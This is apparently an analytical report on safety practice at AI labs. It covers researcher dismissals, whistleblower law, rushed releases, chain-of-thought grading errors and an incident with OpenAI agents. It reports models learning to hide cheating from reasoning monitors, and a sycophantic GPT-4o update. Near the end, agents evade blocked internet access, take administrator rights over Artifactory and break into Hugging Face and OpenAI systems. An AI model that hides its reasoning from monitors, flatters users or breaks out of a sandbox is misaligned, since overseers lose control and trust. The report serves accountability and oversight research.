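Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. By her account, she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

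The three also deny being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They argue they had no motive, because the article damaged their attempt to get several companies to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI responded the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune there had been a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals.

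The two versions agree on some of the facts. By their own account, Korbak talked to METR, Balesni gave materials to outsiders and Wang opened an email meant for someone else. The two sides still dispute whether the three had permission and whether the rules were clear at the time. Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what the information was, who received it and what the policy then said. According to 凤凰网, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but said the kind of information involved was crucial to whether the company had been right to act so drastically.

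OpenAI may have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a secret can give part of it away and employers seldom publish personnel files. Even if its accusation is true, the dismissals could discourage useful work. An evaluator who doesn't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell METR less. But details of how a model escapes monitoring could help attackers or competitors, so a lab needs to control who receives them. The letter asks for written rules on what staff may share with outside assessors, which would reduce both problems.

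The letter also asks OpenAI to avoid developments that make frontier models harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI named METR as one of its first embedded assessors. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether staff now speak to those assessors as freely as Korbak did.

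Wang wrote that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". There are at least two earlier disputes. In 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for some time. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also linked his dismissal to his memo warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings were the reason.

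In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

Three disputes in about two and a half years look like a pattern, but they could also result from a large company punishing leaks and misconduct in every department. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how often OpenAI dismisses people in other departments for the same conduct. Safety staff may also break information rules more often because their jobs bring them into contact with outside experts.

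### Secrecy agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose vested shares, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement, which Vox reported that month, also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the departures from OpenAI's AGI safety staff, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

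Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision and had never used it to take anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, some with Altman's signature. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included similar terms, and said it would not enforce them.

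These agreements limit what anyone can infer from silence before that date. An employee who left OpenAI in 2023 and never criticised it may have been content, or may have kept quiet to protect their savings. The threat of losing shares could have this effect even if the company never took any away.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four things:

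- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom for staff to criticise in public if they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed.

Current and former employees also describe restraints other than contracts. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage also gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. The 2026 letter makes a different complaint, that staff fear losing their jobs for conversations they had thought were allowed.

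### What whistleblower law covers

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, addressed some of the concerns in the 2024 letter. It protects a safety employee who reports a serious danger even if the company has broken no other law. Lab employees' other protections are more general.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem |
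| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| US federal securities law | People who report possible securities violations | Misleading investors, for example about safety | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, since August 2026 | The employer or authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |

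The Californian act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An evaluator who believes that managers are cutting corners on a less dangerous model may have to rely on other laws. New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers but leaves whistleblower protection to general labour law. The European rules offer limited protection to employees in San Francisco.

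The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025, would extend federal protection to people who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. Existing federal law prevents a company from using a secrecy agreement to stop someone from going to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Whistleblowers used that rule in 2024 when they asked the commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements.

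None of this fits the October dismissals well. METR is a private nonprofit, and the California act doesn't list outside evaluators among the people who may receive a protected warning, although the 2024 letter had asked for a route to an independent organisation. The three researchers also say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs, and they don't describe them as whistleblowing.

Senate Bill 53 may prove more useful as a source of evidence. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors and officers at least quarterly. Each warning leaves a dated record of what somebody knew and who heard about it, which investigators need to establish whether a company ignored a problem before an accident.

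### Petitions and donations in place of surveys

An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would avoid much of the bias in resignation letters. Respondents could report whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year and whether they knew where to take one. If 200 people answered and 30% said they had held back a concern, the margin of sampling error would be about six percentage points either way. Missing answers would add more uncertainty. If the survey had gone to 300 people, the share among all 300 could be anywhere from 20% to 53%, depending on how the other 100 would have answered.

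Petitions are a poor substitute for such a survey, but some signatories still work at the labs. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 people backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition about the speed of AI development. Wang and the other dismissed researchers put the number from OpenAI at 394. That would be about 9% of the 4,500 employees the company had in March 2026, or 5% of the 8,000 it planned to have by December. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or worried about their careers, so the figure can't show what most employees think, only that concern extends well beyond the few who resign.

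Employees at Anthropic and Google have signed similar letters. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Their support weakens the objection that only disgruntled former employees complain. Coxon also made a prediction about human extinction, which The News International compares to another researcher's estimate of about 50%. His colleagues were well placed to judge how Anthropic worked, but this gave them no special ability to confirm such a forecast.

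Political donations, unlike signatures, cost money, and in the United States public records list them with the donor's employer. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and to groups backing him. Bores supported states' right to regulate AI safety, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed his candidacy. Anthropic employees and executives donated to the same side. Donation records overrepresent wealthy staff, and opinions about regulation are only loosely related to what a person has seen at work.

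These campaigns may still have changed company policy. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to accept more regulation, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI said it welcomed internal debate but ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology.

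The employees have leverage beyond their formal authority because the best researchers are hard to replace and competitors would gladly hire them. A lab might give way to a famous model-builder and still ignore an evaluator with fewer job offers. A company with hardly any safety staff may never face such a campaign, so a lack of petitions at xAI or Meta would not be a sign of good practice.

### Testimony under oath

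Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026, testified under oath and were subject to cross-examination. Elon Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure, so safety came up mainly as evidence of whether the company had kept to its mission.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence in a recorded deposition. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board, the internal panel that then reviewed releases. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified about a 52-page memo he wrote for board members, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his material had come from Murati, so their accounts are not fully independent.

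Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness at OpenAI, testified that the company became more focused on products during her time there. Under cross-examination, she agreed that building AGI would probably require a lot of money.

Witnesses under oath still have interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever both run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Musk controls xAI. OpenAI has called the lawsuit an attempt by a competitor to slow it down. But Murati's claim concerns a specific statement about a specific review, and the legal department would know what advice it had given. Her claim is therefore much easier to check than Campbell's impression of a changing culture, even if Campbell was right.

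### Which claims have documents behind them

| Claim | Public documents | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made leavers choose between silence and their shares | The agreements and Altman's admission | Already well established |
| Superalignment received far less computing power than OpenAI promised | The 2023 promise | Quarterly allocations and rejected requests |
| OpenAI launches models too quickly for proper care | Published safety reports | Testing schedules and objections before each launch |
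| Altman misdescribed legal advice about a safety review | Murati's sworn deposition | Messages between Altman, Murati and the legal department |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang broke clear information policies | OpenAI's statements and the researchers' letter | The policies then in force and the investigation's findings |
| OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to METR | Korbak's statement | Notes of the dismissal meeting and his messages to METR |

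The best-supported claim in the table concerns contracts, which are documents a departing employee can give to a reporter. Haste and fear are harder to document, so claims about culture will usually look weaker even when they are accurate. Leike's resignation posts became much more persuasive once six other people had described the same refusals to provide computing power. Robinson's essay would also be more persuasive if colleagues came forward with dates and examples, but they have more reason to hesitate after the October dismissals.

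The Safety and Security Committee is in a better position than any journalist to resolve the dispute over the three researchers. It could compare their messages with the policies in force at the time, then publish whether those policies were clear and whether the researchers had broken them. It could do this without revealing the information they had shared.

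## Case reports: decisions to release models

The best way to test complaints about haste, such as Robinson's, is to look at particular launches. A few are documented well enough to show which rule applied, who had doubts and why the company went ahead. The best documented are launches by OpenAI and xAI.

| Release | Rule in force | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions of GPT-4, 2022–23 | The Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed releases | The panel, and OpenAI's directors, who could dismiss the chief executive |
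| GPT-4o, May 2024 | The Preparedness Framework required tests for catastrophic risks | The preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, which advised leaders |
| Update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Failing a safety test could block a launch, but most tests of general behaviour could not | Expert testers, who had no veto |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | xAI's usage policy banned pornographic likenesses of people and sexualised images of children | Safety staff at xAI and X, who could warn managers |

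### What OpenAI's directors knew about safety reviews

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in 2023 was very powerful on paper, and most of its directors had no financial stake in the company. Salib (2024) explains in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the board could dismiss the chief executive or declare that OpenAI had built AGI, which would end Microsoft's right to any further technology.

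OpenAI's directors depended on Sam Altman for much of what they knew. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account in its summary of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. According to Windows Central, an independent director heard about the test from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

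Toner has also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This complaint is weaker, because OpenAI staff considered ChatGPT a low-key research preview and developers already had access to the model behind it. Mira Murati's testimony about false legal advice concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz summarises Hagey's reporting that the company's top lawyer denied giving that advice. Mowshowitz calls the decision not to send that model to the panel "not crazy", but considers lying about the lawyer's opinion unacceptable.

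Nobody has traced an injury to these release decisions. Rosie Campbell testified that the model tested in India posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Mowshowitz suspects the India test had a lasting effect, because conversations from it ended up in the data that trained later models. Such an effect is possible, but nobody has measured it.

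OpenAI's answer rests mainly on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) reports that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who joined after the dismissal, wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

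The WilmerHale finding is too narrow to prove that the dispute had nothing to do with safety, though people often cite it as proof. Toner complained that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A director can believe that a product is safe and still object to a chief executive who misreports its review. The published summary does not indicate whether Altman misreported the approvals.

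The board lacked reliable information, and the directors lost their authority when they used it. More safety staff would not have solved either problem. Employees, who were about to sell shares in a company-arranged offer, sided with Altman, and Microsoft worked to bring him back. He returned within days, and the directors who opposed him stepped down. The board's best information about the India test had come from an employee, so the anonymous hotline that OpenAI set up after the investigation is a sensible remedy for part of the failure.

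### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first major model that OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework. A Washington Post investigation from July 2024 found that the company had fitted the catastrophic-risk tests into one week to meet a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before testing began.

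A member of the preparedness team defended the work anonymously, saying a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat it. The team was evidently short of time rather than money or people. It had practised beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

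In April, the team had also agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea, because evaluators find it easier to report bad news when doing so won't cancel the launch. But the plan could only help with problems that the team found within the week.

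No known harm resulted from the shortened testing, and even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful and promised more time in future. William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a wider pattern of rushed safety work, but he had left in February, so his evidence concerns earlier products.

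Both sides agree that the review lasted one week, so the case is strong evidence that a launch date set the length of a safety review. It doesn't show whether a longer review would have found anything. OpenAI could have tested this cheaply by giving the same team another month with the same model after the launch and comparing the results.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update.

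OpenAI put each update through four kinds of check: automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (a model's confident false statements), but mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

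The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's leaders gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' vague concern and released the model. The company later called this "the wrong call".

The trial results were less independent of the training than they appeared. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in the trial, so the trial was likely to miss the fault that the training had introduced. Expert testing didn't share this weakness, and it was the only check that found a sign of trouble.

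OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health and encourage risky choices, but did not estimate how many users had been harmed.

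The testers mainly lacked authority. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had too little time. More staff might have built a sycophancy test sooner, but the existing staff noticed something wrong without one. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good.

OpenAI's decision to release the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts was harder than it looks in hindsight. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. If these testers had thought every one of them felt off, their doubts in April would have meant little, but if they had rarely complained, overruling them was a serious mistake. OpenAI has the records to show how often testers raised doubts before each update and could publish the figures.

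### Grok and the missing brakes

xAI's chatbot, Grok, had several public failures before the largest one. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, then the company's chief engineer, said that staff had reversed the change once users pointed it out and that "the system is working as it should". It is a poor system of review that relies on customers to find unauthorised changes.

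In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic tirades. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) raised the question of whether users had provoked the posts or the company's own instructions had led to them. xAI released Grok 4 the same month but, The Verge reported, took more than a month to publish its model card, which describes the model and its testing.

Then, in late December, users of Musk's social network X discovered that they could tag Grok under a photograph and have it undress the person shown. According to Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, the nonprofit AI Forensics examined over 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of those showing people had them in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing, and that 2% of images seemed to show someone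 aged 18 or younger. One analysis cited by Salvaggio (2026) put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour, which would produce a million in just over six days. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), gives a total of more than a million.

Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to the Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. But Gold's sources said that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted there, and xAI's own safety team was tiny. Two employees quoted in heise online's *Media report* said Musk had been trying to make Grok more popular since leaving his government job in May. Gold reported that he had also complained to staff about restrictions on the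 image generator.

xAI first answered reporters with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies". Some news reports quoted an apology from Grok, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that the chatbot had written it at a user's request and that the company itself had said nothing. Musk then said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which placed the responsibility on users. Later, with several governments investigating and some countries banning the chatbot, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, in a statement quoted by PBS.

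The small safety team probably made things worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that a company can build a filter that checks whether an image contains a child, but such filters slow responses, use more computing power and block some harmless requests. A filter also needs staff to build and tune it. But the company imposed a restriction within weeks once outside pressure was strong enough, so a shortage of engineers can't be the whole explanation. The people who saw the danger couldn't make the company act, and the person with the power to do so was annoyed by the existing safeguards. Unless that changed, hiring thirty more people might only have produced more warnings.

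### Google, Meta and Anthropic

In a similar case, The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch of Bard, the company's first public answer to ChatGPT, because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, reportedly edited their risk assessment and removed the recommendation against release. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that her edits had corrected mistakes and added some risks to the assessment. On either account, the reviewers lacked the authority to stop the launch.

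Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta standards document allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, along with its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, calling them erroneous. A longer review by the same people might well have reached the same result.

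A company can also change its own safety standard shortly before a release. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. The change may have been reasonable, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic made it for that reason or to make the release easier.

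In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Outside safety experts said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that instance, according to Fortune (2026). Outside critics have nobody to appeal to when a company writes the rule, interprets it and decides whether it has complied.

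### Releases that companies delayed

Delays on safety grounds are harder to document. OpenAI initially held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work, according to Held, so the hurried launch of May 2024 was also a partial delay. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, saying it needed more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August. Caution was particularly valuable there because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra went further, since that model was a flagship.

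These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence of safety staff's influence, because a company may also delay a launch over an unfinished product or a shortage of chips, and will usually prefer to mention the most responsible reason. The most convincing evidence of that influence would be a dated objection from an evaluator, followed by a change to the launch date and then a fix for the problem the evaluator raised.

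### Why the cases cannot give a rate

These cases do not show how often labs skip or shorten reviews, or how often doing so causes harm, because outsiders hear about a bypassed review mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose labs bypass 20 reviews and two of the releases cause visible harm. Reporters investigate and find out about both bypassed reviews. Only one of the other 18 leaks. The public then knows of three bypassed reviews, two of which led to harm, and might conclude that bypassing a review leads to harm two times in three, when the true rate in this example is one in ten.

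The record also omits careful reviews, so we can't tell from the three known cases whether bypassing a review raises the risk of harm. If labs also completed 180 full reviews and 18 of those releases caused the same kind of harm, the risk would be one in ten with or without a full review. If only two of the 180 caused harm, bypassing the review would have raised the risk ninefold.

Leaks and lawsuits also skew the sample toward companies with more people in a position to complain, which partly explains OpenAI's long list of cases. The public learned of the India test and the GPT-4o testing week, even though neither caused known harm, because OpenAI had directors and safety staff who objected and later talked. A company with two or three safety staff has far fewer potential witnesses, and if nobody objects, there may be no public account at all.

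To estimate a rate, an auditor would need a log of every release over a fixed period, including the uneventful ones. For each release, the log should give the planned and actual length of the review, any objections, who overruled them and what problems appeared afterwards. It should also include cancelled releases, because otherwise it would leave out the reviews that worked best.

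## Case reports: errors in training, testing and monitoring

The release cases mostly concern what managers did with the results of safety work. Errors in the work itself are better evidence about whether a weak organisation damages that work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published accounts of such errors in 2026. Some involved the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. In others, models being tested broke into real companies' computers.

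### How grading the reasoning teaches a model to hide

A model's chain of thought is useful to safety staff because models often write down their plans there, even plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a second language model to monitor this reasoning. The monitor detected models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems.

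When OpenAI lowered the score of any attempt whose reasoning mentioned cheating, it found that most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intentions.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time, while a cheat always produces an answer that would pass if the cheating went unnoticed. The grader, a program or model that scores each attempt, rejects every cheat disclosed in the reasoning but only a fifth of other cheats. A pass earns 1 point and a failure earns 0.

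| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 0.8 |

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores best, which here is silent cheating. If the grader could not see the reasoning, it would catch a fifth of all cheats, and open and silent cheating would both score 0.8 on average. The model would still learn to cheat, but hiding the cheating would not raise its score, so safety staff could read about it in the model's reasoning and fix the task.

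This is why researchers want labs to keep a model's reasoning hidden from its graders. A lab trains a model on many kinds of task with different graders, and it can mistakenly give any of them the full transcript, including the reasoning.

### The same mistake at three labs

Anthropic made this mistake more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects the cases from Anthropic's own disclosures. In the largest, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. It was limited to office work, tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and a small set of scientific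 and technical problems.

A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

OpenAI found its own cases by building a program to detect them and applying it to past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of the language models OpenAI used as graders could read the reasoning of the models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, so even well-informed outsiders could not tell it was happening.

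Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a similar accident at Google. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned ones. Google used the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

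Google's case is the most informative about harm because the company measured the hiding. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases show that graders could see the models' reasoning, but do not show how much the models learned from this. The lack of a known case at Meta or xAI is weak evidence of better practice, since OpenAI found its own only by building a tool to look for it.

### Whether the repetition shows a weak process

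Redwood Research is more worried by the repetition than by any single error. It argues that Anthropic, having noticed the small error in Opus 4.6, should have changed its process so that the error could not recur. The larger error affected the same model, so a thorough search at that point could have found it before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all kept the reasoning out of the score. It estimates that noticing the large error would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

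The first estimate is easy to check. Redwood Research suggests that somebody could have inspected 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.92^100 = 99.98%

Even 36 examples would give a 95% chance of revealing the more common error. If the rarer error affects 0.01% of episodes, 100 examples would reveal it only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000. For errors that rare, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score changes.

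A couple of person-weeks is very little for a company with thousands of employees, so a staff shortage is a poor explanation for Anthropic's error, unless the few people who understood the problem were all busy with something more urgent. A better explanation is that nobody was responsible for checking. Anyone who did check would also have needed to know that visible reasoning was a fault, which may have been unclear because the company had once sent mixed messages about it.

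The case doesn't show that all of Anthropic's safety work is careless. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's claims about the safety of its models do not depend much on readable reasoning, and it thinks the company is more careful with work that matters more to those claims. One reader also doubted that the 8% error had done any harm, because a grader checking whether an office task is finished has no reason to score the model's reasoning. Another replied that graders often check general standards of conduct as well, and would mark down an attempt if the reasoning included a plan to cheat.

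Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's models do, but he does not think these accidents are the main cause. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so ordinary training on answers may affect how it reasons. If so, keeping reasoning completely separate from scores would solve only part of the problem.

### How much harm OpenAI's error did

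OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading had probably not made its models much harder to monitor. It showed Redwood Research a draft of its evidence and added information after the reviewers complained of gaps.

The evidence came from several tests. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. OpenAI's measure of monitorability (how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading what the model writes) stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the measure did not change. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on the reasoning and looked for signs of hiding. All but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

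Redwood Research wrote that this removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about using the models. The rest of its concern was about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scores, and the grader marks down only those. The share of all attempts affected would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while its reasoning stayed readable in every other way, so the monitorability measure would not move. The reviewer put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

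Because of an arithmetic error, the review gives the affected share as 150 in a million instead of 15, which makes the pressure in its example look ten times stronger than it is. The corrected figure weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Redwood Research's main point was that frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share of one could exceed all the training in most published experiments. OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret, so outsiders can't check whether this holds for 15 in a million.

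The reviewer found the evidence reasonable if OpenAI was reporting honestly, but unconvincing to anyone who assumed the company had selected it to reassure people. This limits what such an outside review can establish. OpenAI's technical remedy depends less on trust between teams, because a program that scans training runs will catch a faulty grader even if the people who built the grader never heard of the rule.

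Keeping reasoning readable may also require labs to track which models an old mistake affected, long after the staff who made it have moved on. OpenAI trains some models on the output of earlier ones, and Redwood Research warns that a later model could learn bad behavior from a flawed predecessor.

### From impossible tasks to Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, readable reasoning helped OpenAI reconstruct how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, traces the behaviour to ordinary training tasks in the spring.

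On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with approved software. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found and answered such notes, and Artifactory became an improvised message board.

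| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | On-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
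| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody connected the activity with an attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the test and discover the link with Hugging Face |

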